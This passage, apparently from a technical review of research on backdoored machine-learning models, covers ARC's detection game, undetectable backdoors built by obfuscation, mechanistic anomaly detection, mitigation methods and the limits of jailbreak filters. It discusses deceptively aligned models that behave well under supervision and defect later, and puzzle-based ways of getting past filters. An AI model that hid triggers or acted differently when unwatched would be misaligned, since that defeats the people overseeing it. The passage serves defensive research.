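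In general, the answer depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, models that approve every loan up to some limit have VC dimension 1. They can approve or refuse any single amount, but given two amounts, none of them refuses the smaller and approves the larger. Models with both a minimum and a maximum have VC dimension 2, because they cannot approve the smallest and largest of three amounts while refusing the middle one. According to ARC, the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters.

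Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, where d is the VC dimension. They also prove that some attacker can always limit the defender's probability of winning to at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, although guessing still guarantees ½. Reliable defence is therefore possible exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d.

The upper limit comes from an attacker who takes d inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers, and sets the original's answers on all but one of them by coin toss. The attacker then flips the answer on the trigger. The flipped answer is as random as the others, and the answers on the other inputs don't reveal what it should have been, so once ε reaches 1/(d − 1), the defender can only guess.

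The defender predicts what the original function would have output on the input being checked. To do this, it labels random inputs with the suspect model's outputs, trains a new model on them and runs that model on the input being checked. It repeats this many times with fresh random inputs and takes a majority vote. If the majority output differs from the suspect model's, the defender rejects the input. ARC calls this "distillation plus ensembling", where distillation means training one model on another's outputs and ensembling means combining several models.

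A larger sample makes the new model more accurate, but it is also more likely to include inputs on which the backdoored function differs from the original, which could teach the new model the backdoor. As a compromise, Christiano and colleagues use samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs.

Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. Each sample contains 200,000 inputs. The best known prediction method errs on at most d/200,000 = 0.5% of random inputs, and the chance that a sample includes any input affected by the backdoor is at most 20%. After 2,000 rounds, fewer than a quarter of the votes will almost certainly have come from affected samples. The majority can then be wrong only if ordinary prediction errors make another quarter of the votes wrong, which has at most a 2% chance of happening. The chance of a false alarm on an innocent model is at most 1%. Overall, the defender wins at least 98.5%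 of the time, and no method could guarantee more than 99.95%.

More rounds would barely improve the guarantee, because some inputs may be hard to predict from any sample. If the backdoor affected one input in 10,000 instead, the formula's guarantee would be no better than guessing.

### Defending without learning

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time, so running it for 2,000 rounds is impractical for all but tiny problems. Some classes have much faster learning algorithms. A class is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples to find a rule that is very likely to be nearly right, whatever the distribution of the examples and whichever function in the class labels them. Christiano and colleagues show that any such class also has an efficient defence, because the defender can use the faster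 algorithm in each round.

A defender can sometimes recognise a backdoor trigger even when the function is not learnable. Suppose each function in a class gives answers that look random, except on one special input that has its own answer, and the function's description openly lists this exception. Nobody can learn such a function from examples, but a defender who can read the description only has to check whether the input is the listed exception.

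Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is contrived, and offer decision trees as a more natural one. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and each path ends in a leaf that gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a path with k different questions covers a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. The defender runs the tree once on the input and rejects it if the path is too long.

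For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and an error rate of 1%, "too long" means 17 questions or more. In a tree without a backdoor, fewer than 1% of random inputs follow a path that long, because each leaf at that depth receives fewer than one input in 100,000. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that follows the same path as the trigger in both trees. If they may disagree on fewer than one input in ten billion, the two paths must contain at least 34 questions between them. The path in the original tree usually has at most 16 questions, so the path in the backdoored tree has at least 18, and the defender rejects the trigger.

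Running the defence takes no longer than using the decision tree itself, but nobody knows whether any efficient algorithm can learn such trees from random examples. Christiano and colleagues call the defence mechanistic because it uses how the model reaches its answer and never runs the model on other inputs.

The idea does not carry over easily to other models. For a formula built from AND and OR gates, a defender might look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats this check. The original formula approves a form if its last two boxes are ticked. The backdoored version also approves one other form, with every box except the last ticked. The obvious way to write this version includes a part that almost never becomes active. But Read's version spreads the exception over many gates, and on random forms every gate receives each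 combination of inputs at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula before checking it might expose the backdoor, but nobody has yet turned this into a general defence.

### A backdoor hidden by obfuscation

Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is impossible for a rich enough class of functions, such as polynomial-size Boolean circuits. These are networks of logic gates and are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

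A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to assign an answer to every input, and the answers look random to anyone without the key. The function is puncturable if the key's owner can make a modified key that gives the right answer for every input except one chosen input, and reveals nothing useful about the answer for that input. The other tool is indistinguishability obfuscation, whose guarantee covers only programs that compute the same function.

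The attacker's original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a full key. When the referee announces the trigger, the attacker punctures the key at that input, stores the opposite of the correct answer there, and obfuscates the result. The backdoored function differs from the original only on the trigger.

Because the two programs compute different functions, the proof inserts a third program between them:

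| Program | Key | Answer at the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Full | Computed with the key, correct |
| Intermediate | Punctured | Stored, correct |
| Backdoored | Punctured | Stored, wrong |

The original and intermediate programs give the same answer on every input, so no efficient defender can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The intermediate and backdoored programs differ only in one stored answer. Anyone who could tell them apart could distinguish the correct answer from the wrong one using only the punctured key, and puncturing rules that out. The defender therefore has only a negligible advantage over guessing when trying to tell the original program from the backdoored one.

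The obstacle here is purely computational. The backdoor affects only one input in 2ⁿ, well below the limit in the positive theorem, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. This result is worse for defenders than static undetectability, because the defender is given the trigger and still can't recognise it. However, the functions in the proof approve and refuse as if at random, and a bank would not use such a model. The theorem shows that no efficient defence works for all circuits, but leaves open whether one works for the networks that people actually train.

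### Training in the role of the attacker

Christiano and colleagues designed the game as a model of deceptive alignment, with training as the attacker. D stands for the training distribution, f for a fully cooperative model and f* for a deceptively aligned one.

The positive theorem suggests that a defender with unlimited computing power should be able to catch a deception that survives training, because such a deception should be rare enough. If the deceptive model differed from the cooperative one on more than about one input in d, the difference would show up repeatedly in training, and training would tend to remove it. This assumes that developers increase training data in proportion to the number of parameters.

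ARC doubts that this conclusion holds, because a deceptive model's trigger isn't random. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a trigger depends on what the model has worked out about its situation. Distillation plus ensembling works because fresh random samples will probably miss a randomly chosen trigger, so the new models can learn the original's behaviour. But if ordinary training led one model to deceive, it may lead the new models to do the same. They would then all defect in 2032, their vote would match the suspect model's output, and the defender would accept the input.

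Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defence that does not train from scratch. The defender picks a random function near the suspect one, with a probability that falls exponentially as the two disagree more often, and compares their answers on the given input. The guarantee is as good as before up to a logarithmic factor. They consider this defence more promising in practice, partly because it might detect odd behaviour already present in the original. But both defences are forms of regularisation, which replaces a strange function with a more typical one that behaves similarly. ARC worries that deception may not be strange in this sense. Reasoning about how to reach a goal is a general strategy, and a method that favours general strategies may favour a model that uses such reasoning to deceive.

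A mechanistic defence could avoid the problem by recognising the part of the model that detects when the model is no longer in training. The defence would not depend on other training runs producing the same part. However, the main example of such a defence is still for decision trees, which are far simpler than language models.

The negative theorem also carries over imperfectly to ordinary trained networks. The proof rules out every efficient tool for the case it covers, but ordinary networks may be hard to understand only because current tools are not good enough.

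### Using a record of training

A developer also knows things about its model that the defender in the game does not. ARC compares the secret key that would expose the backdoor in the obfuscation proof to a full record of training, including the data and every change to the weights. It proposes studying a version of the game in which the defender sees all the attacker's computations. It also proposes versions in which the original function must come from a dataset or the attacker has limited computing power.

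The analogy is encouraging, but a key is short and its use is obvious, whereas a training record consists of an enormous number of small changes to the weights, and nobody has labelled the ones that matter.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) analyses an attacker who can insert a backdoor only through the labels of the training examples. If training on these examples installs the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs, then training has learned that rule from examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is cryptographically hard to learn.

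Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret behind the trigger was a single position in the input. Both stayed at chance when learning the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

This means an attacker who can only poison labels cannot plant a backdoor like the one in ARC's proof, where the attacker writes the function directly. But the defender needs representative examples of triggers, which might come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigating an incident. This is a serious problem for deceptive alignment, because the model may never have misbehaved. The theorem also does not cover detecting that a backdoor exists.

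ARC has since made the training record central to its research plan. In 2026 an ARC researcher described the intended steps: watch training, note each new piece of structure as the weights acquire it, and use these notes to estimate how often the finished model would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. If the model learned a scientific fact that humans did not know, the notes would include it, so a harmful plan that relied on the fact would still affect the estimate. Extracting all such facts from the finished weights may be infeasible, for the same cryptographic reasons as in the obfuscation theorem.

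No working version exists. The researcher calls many of the ideas about recording structure half-baked, and writes that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the organisation in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI. He gives less than even odds to the riskiest assumption, that explaining what a network has learned is not much harder than training it.

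### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag an output when the model has produced it by an unusual internal process, without fully explaining either that process or the normal one. A bank could use it to check whether the model approved an application for the same kind of reason as in earlier, trusted approvals. ARC proposed the idea in 2022. According to the ARC researcher, nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and by 2026 ARC had mostly set it aside to work on explaining networks first. Other groups have been testing practical versions.

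Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like "Bob". Their detectors learned normal behaviour from easy Alice questions, then had to pick out the Bob cases among harder questions. In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt contained the same name, so a detector could succeed just by recognising the name. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each type, detection became harder on nearly every task.

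Johnston and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous case a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Some detectors did very well on arithmetic, but for Llama 3.1 8B the average scores on all other tasks were below 0.8, and many were close to 0.5. No detector worked across all models and tasks. They conclude that the technique may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use needs better detectors and tests.

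Most of these detectors look for unusual activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes an input. But an attacker can train a backdoored model so that its activations look normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that doesn't use activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and measures how well each altered model still predicts the original model's answer on the suspect input. It does the same for a set of trusted examples. If two inputs rely on the same mechanisms in the model, the same changes should disrupt both, so the detector flags an input if its results don't rise and fall with those of the trusted examples.

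In one test, a model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography implied they were a software engineer. The best of four activation-based detectors scored 0.76, and the new method scored 0.98. On a model trained to disguise its activations, the scores were 0.91 and 1.00. These are strong results, but nobody had trained that model to evade the new detector. The method also requires much more computation than looking at activations, and it was tested on language models with at most 8 billion parameters.

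A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. Keenan and colleagues suggest that users might set the threshold to flag, for example, 5% of trusted inputs. At that threshold, a bank with a million honest applications would have to investigate about 50,000 of them. Some would be unusual for harmless reasons, such as coming from a new type of customer.

Whether the approach would work on deceptive alignment depends on how the deception operates. Keenan and colleagues need trusted examples on which both the model's output and its internal process are normal. A deceptively aligned model might check every input for signs of supervision, cooperating when it finds them and defecting when it does not. The same internal process would then produce its good behaviour on the trusted examples and its bad behaviour later, so a detector that looks for an unfamiliar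 process might find none.

Even planted backdoors may present this difficulty. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies the GAPERON models, whose developers included harmless triggers in training. It argues that a backdoor acquired during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, may work through the model's normal machinery instead of adding its own. If so, detectors that look for unusual activations would tend to miss it. Many of the backdoors in detection experiments, including those in the language models that Keenan and colleagues tested, come from a short round of extra training on a finished model, so success in detecting them may not carry over to backdoors acquired during pre-training.

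## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A planted backdoor helps the firm only if it still works when a customer submits a doctored application. The bank can therefore try to break the backdoor without knowing whether it exists. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues considered three ways of protecting the bank: verifying how the firm trained the model, training the model further, and adding noise to its inputs.

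### Verifying the training

The firm can use a cryptographic proof to convince the bank that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data, so the bank doesn't have to repeat the training. To rule out the backdoor in random Fourier features, the proof must also cover the random numbers. The bank could supply them, or the firm could prove that it drew them properly. Several servers could also generate them with a coin-flipping protocol, which gives truly random results if at least one server is honest.

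If the program, the data and the random numbers are all honest, the model is honest by definition, so it doesn't matter that a backdoor would have been undetectable. But producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The bank must also know which program the firm should run, which is unlikely if it hired the firm for its expertise. Alam and Saalmann (2026) add in their MIT lecture notes, *Backdoors in ML*, that cryptography cannot stop someone from feeding false data into a program that then runs exactly as promised. A proof of honest training also does not protect against faults that honest training produces, such as deceptive alignment.

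### Training the model further

The bank can't rely on a few rounds of further training to disrupt a backdoor by accident. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the model's errors, so it leaves a weight alone if such a change has no effect. In the signature backdoor, the part of the network that checks signatures finds no valid signature on ordinary applications. If that part ends in a ReLU unit, its output stays at zero, and small changes to its weights make no difference. Further training then adjusts the rest of the network and leaves the backdoor intact.

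Goldwasser and colleagues also show how an attacker can protect an entire network. The attacker places three copies of it side by side and adds a final unit that returns the majority answer. Changing any one weight affects at most one copy, so the majority answer stays the same. Every gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent never changes the weights. The bank would probably notice this version, because its extra training would fail to correct even ordinary mistakes. The theorem also doesn't cover other kinds of change, such as altering many weights at random. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether an attacker can make their white-box backdoors survive further training.

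### Adding noise to inputs

The third remedy, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many noisy copies of an application and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no change to the input smaller than R can alter the smoothed answer, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that receive the majority answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. R is about 2.33σ if 99% of the copies agree, but about 0.25σ if 60% do.

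This holds for any model, however malicious. But R must exceed the size of the trigger, which the bank doesn't know. An attacker who knows how much noise the bank adds can use a larger trigger, or protect the signature with an error-correcting code so that it survives the noise. The bank could add more noise, but that blurs the differences between applicants, and with enough noise the model gives everybody the same answer.

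Smoothing also fails if the attacker corrupts a whole neighbourhood of inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority whose supplier hides a whitelist in a fraud detector, so that certain people's returns always pass. If the detector also passes every return that closely resembles theirs, the noisy copies all get the same wrong answer. The supplier can do this for a few people without noticeably reducing the detector's overall accuracy.

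### Correcting a program that is usually right

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by querying the model far from the input in question, using a technique from the 1980s. They illustrate it with a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Take n = 100, so that results wrap round to 0 after 99. To compute 27 + 58, a user picks a random number, say 64, and calls P three times:

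1. Add 64 to 27, which gives 91.
2. Subtract 64 from 58, which gives −6, or 94 after wrapping round.
3. Add 91 and 94, which gives 185, or 85 after wrapping round.

The 64 cancels out, so the result is the answer to the original sum. If errors on the three calls are independent, all three are correct with probability 0.85³, or about 0.61. The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, without ever learning which sums P gets wrong. After 101 attempts the majority is wrong about 1% of the time, and after 501 attempts about once in ten million.

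This version works because the errors are scattered at random. An attacker could instead corrupt every addition that begins with 27, which is only 1% of all additions, and the first call would then always fail. Alam and Saalmann describe a method that withstands such an attacker when the correct answers follow a linear rule f, or more generally a polynomial, in arithmetic modulo a prime. To find f at an input x\*, the defender picks a random vector b, queries the model at x\* + b and x\* + 2b, and uses

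f(x\*) = 2f(x\* + b) − f(x\* + 2b).

Each of the two queries is by itself a uniformly random input, whatever x\* is. If the model is wrong on at most one input in six, both answers are correct at least two-thirds of the time, and a majority vote over enough repeated attempts brings the probability of a correct result close to one. The attacker therefore gains nothing by concentrating errors around x\*. To control the answer there, the attacker would have to corrupt a large share of all inputs, which a simple accuracy test would reveal.

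A problem is randomly self-reducible if someone can solve it for any chosen input by combining the solutions for random inputs. This is a property of the task, so the defender can rely on it without knowing how the suspect model works.

### Secure mitigation

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare their approach to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They define secure mitigation formally by comparison with a clean model.

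Let D be the true distribution of inputs and labels. For each D, the defender has in mind a distribution G\* of clean models, such as the models it would get by doing the training itself. A mitigator receives a suspect model f and possibly some trustworthy examples from D, and produces a model g. Let G be the distribution of g. The mitigator is secure if, for every f whose error rate on D is at most ε₀,

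distance(G, G\*) is negligible, and g has an error rate of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

The definition fixes G\* before the attacker chooses f. An honest model and a backdoored one must therefore lead to practically the same distribution of results, so the attacker can't influence them. The bank can check the condition on f's error rate by measuring the model's accuracy. Mitigation must also take far fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the bank could satisfy the definition by throwing f away and starting again.

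The clean model may be wrong about a particular application, and secure mitigation guarantees only that the firm did not choose the mistake. This is a weaker requirement than in ARC's backdoor game, where the defender has to work out the original function's output. Secure mitigation is harder in another way, because the attacker may choose which input to attack, whereas ARC's referee draws the trigger at random. The defender gets some help in return, because the data and true labels come from nature rather than from the attacker, as they do in ARC's game.

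A global mitigator produces a whole clean model. A local mitigator takes one input and returns only the clean model's answer to it, which can take much less computation. The methods for correcting sums are local.

### What the true labels must look like

The global method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues applies to functions of yes-or-no inputs. If we write each input as +1 or −1, every such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some subset of the inputs. A function is Fourier-heavy with threshold τ if every weight is zero or at least τ in absolute value. Shallow decision trees have this property, as do functions that depend on only a few of their inputs.

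The mitigator uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which queries the suspect model to find the parities with large weights. If the model is accurate enough, each of its weights is within τ/3 of the true weight. Parities in the true function then have weights of at least 2τ/3 in the suspect model, and the others have at most τ/3. A cut-off between these values gives the same list of parities for every sufficiently accurate model, backdoored or not. The mitigator then discards the suspect model and estimates the weights of the listed parities from trustworthy examples.

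The suspect model must be extremely accurate. For decision trees that ask at most three questions, τ is ¼, and the model may be wrong on at most one input in 2,304. For trees that ask ten questions about a form with 1,024 boxes, the limit is about one input in 38 million. The true labels must fit such a tree equally closely, and every way of filling in the form must be equally likely. Loan repayments are far less predictable than that. When the conditions do hold, the mitigator can save a great deal of computation. It runs in polynomial time, whereas the standard method of learning ten-question trees from random examples could take on the order of 10³⁰ steps.

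Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give a local mitigator for true labels that are close to a linear function of real numbers. It picks two random points on a straight line through x\*, queries the model at both, and extends the line through the two answers to x\*. It repeats this with other lines and takes the median. Learning a linear function with n inputs from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples, but the mitigator needs no examples, and its number of queries does not grow with n.

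The defender has to choose the points carefully. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed in a ball and x\* is at its centre. In 100 dimensions, only about one input in 10³⁰ lies within half the radius of the centre, because nearly all the volume is close to the surface. If the defender picked points evenly along a line from the centre to the surface, half of them would fall in this inner region, and the attacker could corrupt all of it with no visible loss of accuracy. The mitigator therefore favours points near the surface, so that each query is distributed like an ordinary input.

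Those points are far from x\*, so small errors in the model's answers grow when the mitigator extends the line. Suppose a model with 100 input features predicts how much money a loan will lose, and the bank wants the clean prediction to be accurate to within $1,000. The theorem requires the suspect model to be accurate to within 50 cents on nearly all inputs. The attacker can still fully control the clean prediction within the $1,000 margin. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined method uses some trustworthy examples to estimate the bias the attacker introduced and subtract it. The predictions are then correct on average for every input, and errors grow by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n.

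The same idea works for polynomials of degree d, with d + 1 points on each line. The number of queries grows only in proportion to d, but errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable for a defender who has no trustworthy examples and wants the true value at x\*. For example, one function might be zero everywhere, and another might equal 1 minus the squared distance from the centre of a 100-dimensional ball. They differ by only about 0.02 on a typical random input, but by 1 at the centre. A defender querying a model that is accurate to within a few hundredths almost everywhere cannot tell which function is the true one.

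### When mitigation is no cheaper than learning

Mitigation can beat training from scratch only because the defender can query the suspect model on inputs of its choice. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that such queries give no general advantage if the defender knows nothing about how inputs are distributed. Suppose a method works for every distribution. A learner with no model to query could collect a large random sample, treat it as the whole population, and look up the answers to the method's queries in it. The result would also be accurate on the real population, so random examples would have been enough. This argument fails if the method only has to work for evenly spread inputs, because a finite sample is not evenly spread. This is one reason the positive results assume a uniform distribution.

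Even with uniform inputs, the true labels may have no structure to exploit. Suppose a separate coin toss decides the correct answer for each possible form, so that knowing some answers doesn't help with the others. A mitigator that uses k examples and q queries can then do no better than remember the answers it gets and guess the rest. The bank might as well train a new model, because a learner can match the mitigator with about 2(k + q) random examples, which is enough to see k + q different forms if that number is a small fraction of the total.

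This lower bound applies to a defender with black-box access. ARC's obfuscation theorem gives a similar result for efficient defenders who can read the model. The functions it uses also look random. Real tasks have more structure, but nobody has a general test for whether a task has enough of the right kind of structure for a defender to remove the backdoor.

### Classification and generation

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares mitigation with runtime detection. In its setting, an honest trainer produces a model, and an attacker who has studied the model submits an input meant to make it fail. A detector must raise the alarm whenever the model's answer would be wrong. A mitigator must either give a correct answer of its own or raise the alarm. Neither may raise more than a few false alarms on ordinary inputs.

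For classification, they prove that a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. Anyone with a detector can build a mitigator by returning the model's answer and passing on any alarm. Anyone with a mitigator can build a detector by comparing its answer with the model's and raising an alarm if the two differ. The comparison works because each input has only one correct answer.

The proof assumes an honest trainer, and Gluch and Goldwasser point out that the equivalence is less clear when the trainer may have planted a backdoor. A bank with a local mitigator could still compare the model's answer to each loan application with the mitigator's. A difference would suggest that the model had made a mistake on that application, but wouldn't show whether the firm had planted it. This is compatible with the theorems on static detection, because here the bank has the trigger.

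The comparison fails for generation, where a prompt can have many good answers. Two honest models asked for a letter will almost never write the same one, so a detector that compared their letters would raise a false alarm nearly every time. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task and prove that a defender can protect it by mitigation but not by detection.

In this task, each question has a difficulty level, and a correct answer to a question at level k is itself a question at level k + √k or higher, with √k rounded down. Answering questions at level k takes about k training examples, because an answer must contain a proof that its author holds enough different digital signatures, and the author has to collect these from the examples.

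Suppose the trainer uses 10,000 examples, which lets the model answer questions up to about level 10,000. The attacker starts with an easy question and keeps feeding the model's answers back to it as new questions. After about 200 rounds, the attacker has a question slightly too hard for the model. Half of the task's ordinary questions are encrypted in a form the model can work on without decrypting. The attacker encrypts the hard question too, and no efficient detector can then tell it from an ordinary one, even with many more examples than the trainer used.

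A mitigator needs only a few hundred examples that the attacker has not seen. It uses them to make a model slightly stronger than the original. A slight improvement is enough because an attacker with far fewer than 10,000 examples of its own cannot find a much harder question. The mitigator answers every question with the stronger model, so it never has to recognise the attack.

The proof relies on advanced cryptographic tools and a task constructed only for the proof. It therefore shows that mitigation can succeed where detection is impossible, but gives no reason to think this is common. The defender in the proof gains an advantage by holding back some resources until the attacker has committed to an input, and a real developer could do the same. Gluch and Goldwasser compare this to the industry's shift towards using more computation when a model answers.

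### Open-ended language models

None of these methods yet applies to a general language model. A defender would first need a way to replace a suspicious prompt with random, typical prompts whose answers together determine the answer to the original. Nobody knows how to do that for a task such as summarising a contract. In April 2026, Alam and Saalmann still listed as an open question whether natural language allows this kind of replacement, called random self-reduction, in any meaningful way.

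The other steps are also hard to carry over to language models. The bank can count a loan classifier's errors, but an open-ended answer has no single correct label to check it against. Majority votes and medians have no obvious equivalent for essays. The defender would also have to define a distribution of clean language models, and training one to serve as the standard would take as much work as mitigation is supposed to save. ARC's distillation plus ensembling needs no algebraic structure, but it involves training many new models. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues suggest searching for broader families of suitable tasks, and for methods that use the model's weights instead of only querying it.

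If someone found such a method, it might also help against deceptive alignment. Each query would look like an ordinary test input, so a deceptively aligned model would answer it honestly. The defender could then combine these answers into an answer to the real prompt. This would work only if the model couldn't distinguish testing from real use in some other way, such as by the date or a memory of earlier queries.

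When a task has the right structure, mitigation lets the bank keep using a model that it can't inspect reliably, without the loan limits that constraint would impose even on an honest model. But the bank still won't know whether to trust the firm with the next contract. The guarantee also depends on repayments following the kind of rule that the method assumes. If they don't, a cap on the size of each loan would still limit the damage.

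## Filters on prompts and outputs

Nobody knows how to apply the mitigation methods of the previous section to open-ended language models, so developers often put filters around them instead. Suppose the bank buys a language model from the same firm to answer customers' questions. It can add a prompt filter to block harmful requests and an output filter to block harmful answers. People try to get past such safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get help the model should refuse. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), adding a filter is much cheaper and easier than retraining a model, especially when someone discovers a jailbreak after release.

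The main theorems on filters come from *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (July 2025), which Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) revised for a conference as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. In their set-up, the filter's trainers can query the model freely, but while in use, the filter cannot read the model's weights. The filter must let nearly all ordinary prompts through, because otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

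The prompt filter must also run much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic because large filters add cost and delay. Meta's filter Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) give two further reasons in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a talk by Gluch at MIT. If a filter were as capable as the untrusted model, people could use the filter instead. They would also have to align the filter, which would be as hard as aligning the model.

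### Why the gap in computing power matters

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. In a 1996 design, opening the puzzle means squaring a number many times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n. For example, if n is 77 and the starting number is 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16.

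Whoever made the puzzle can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Since 77 is 7 × 11, powers of 2 modulo 77 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves 4, and 2⁴ is 16. If n is the product of two secret primes with hundreds of digits, nobody else knows a shortcut. Extra processors do not help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

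Ball and colleagues modify an ordinary language model so that it looks for a puzzle hidden in each prompt. If it finds one, it does the squarings needed to solve it and obeys the request inside. On ordinary prompts it almost always behaves like the original. A filter without time to do the squarings cannot tell prompts that contain puzzles from ordinary ones, so it must block both or let both through. Ball and colleagues prove that such a model exists for any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts, if the puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe.

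The theorem covers only filters that run much faster than the model. If the model takes about t steps to produce each token, the filter must take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and t were a trillion, the limit would be a million steps, so the theorem would not cover a filter that did a hundredth of the model's work, which is ten billion steps. The same construction might still defeat that filter, because nobody knows how to open the puzzle in far fewer than t steps, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The filter's advantage over guessing also shrinks more slowly than the usual definition of computational indistinguishability requires.

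Two variants of the theorem hold even if the filter is more powerful than the model. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or has a public key that the attacker can use, no efficient filter can recognise the harmful prompts, because it would have to break the cryptography, as with the signature backdoor.

### Who built the model

All these results involve a model built to obey hidden requests. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that the theorem therefore does not show that people can jailbreak an arbitrary deployed model. The word "always" in the title of the Quanta Magazine article overstates what the proof shows.

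The theorem does apply to the bank, which doesn't know what the firm put into its model. Ball and colleagues argue that an outside body that imposes a filter without seeing inside the models needs the filter to work for all of them, so a single counterexample is enough to show that the filter is inadequate. A developer that puts a filter around its own honestly trained model is in a better position, because it knows that nobody added a puzzle solver.

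Even so, an honest model may understand a disguised request that a weaker filter cannot. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers inspired by the theorem exploited this gap in several commercial systems in October 2025, without real cryptography. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* also warns against dismissing contrived attacks. In 2016, a thief stole over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that people had considered a theoretical edge case.

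### Answers whose harm is hard to recognise

Output filters have more information than prompt filters, since they receive both the prompt and the answer. But Ball and colleagues prove that for any model whose answers vary enough, there is a modified model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the modified model's harmful answers from the original model's ordinary ones. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

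In this proof, the answer contains the time-lock puzzle, and the measure of harm depends on the message inside. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this measure, which represents what eventually happens in the world and may take far more computation to work out than the filter can do. The proof can use a puzzle easy enough to open in practice, but then it covers only correspondingly weaker filters.

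Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem concerns harm that is hard to recognise. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client. A bank could struggle to detect similar harm in a long lending strategy, but would find it much easier to catch an answer that states a customer's account number.

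Ball and colleagues also consider filters that rewrite prompts instead of just blocking them, a form of mitigation. The proof relies on watermarks, hidden signals in a text that only someone with a secret key can detect. If a watermark survives every rewording the filter may use, a model with the key can still recognise a marked prompt and misbehave. A filter that changes the text more drastically could destroy the watermark, but it might also change what an honest customer was asking. They note that nobody can yet make watermarks that survive all edits.

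### Where judgement has to sit

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* concludes that an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. In its theorem on prompt filters, the harmful request becomes readable only after the model has done the computation needed to uncover it. This is a good reason to judge the request at that point, inside the model or with access to its internal state. The theorem gives no reason to trust the model's own judgement, though, because the model in the proof is malicious and asking it to screen its own requests would not help.

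The thesis also challenges a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to build "Scientist AIs", which explain the world without pursuing goals, and to use them as guards for AI agents. Ball and colleagues argue that a guard less intelligent than the agent would miss some harmful requests, while an equally intelligent one would make the untrusted agent unnecessary. However, a system might be trustworthy partly because it never acts, and it could then be a good guard without being able to replace the agent.

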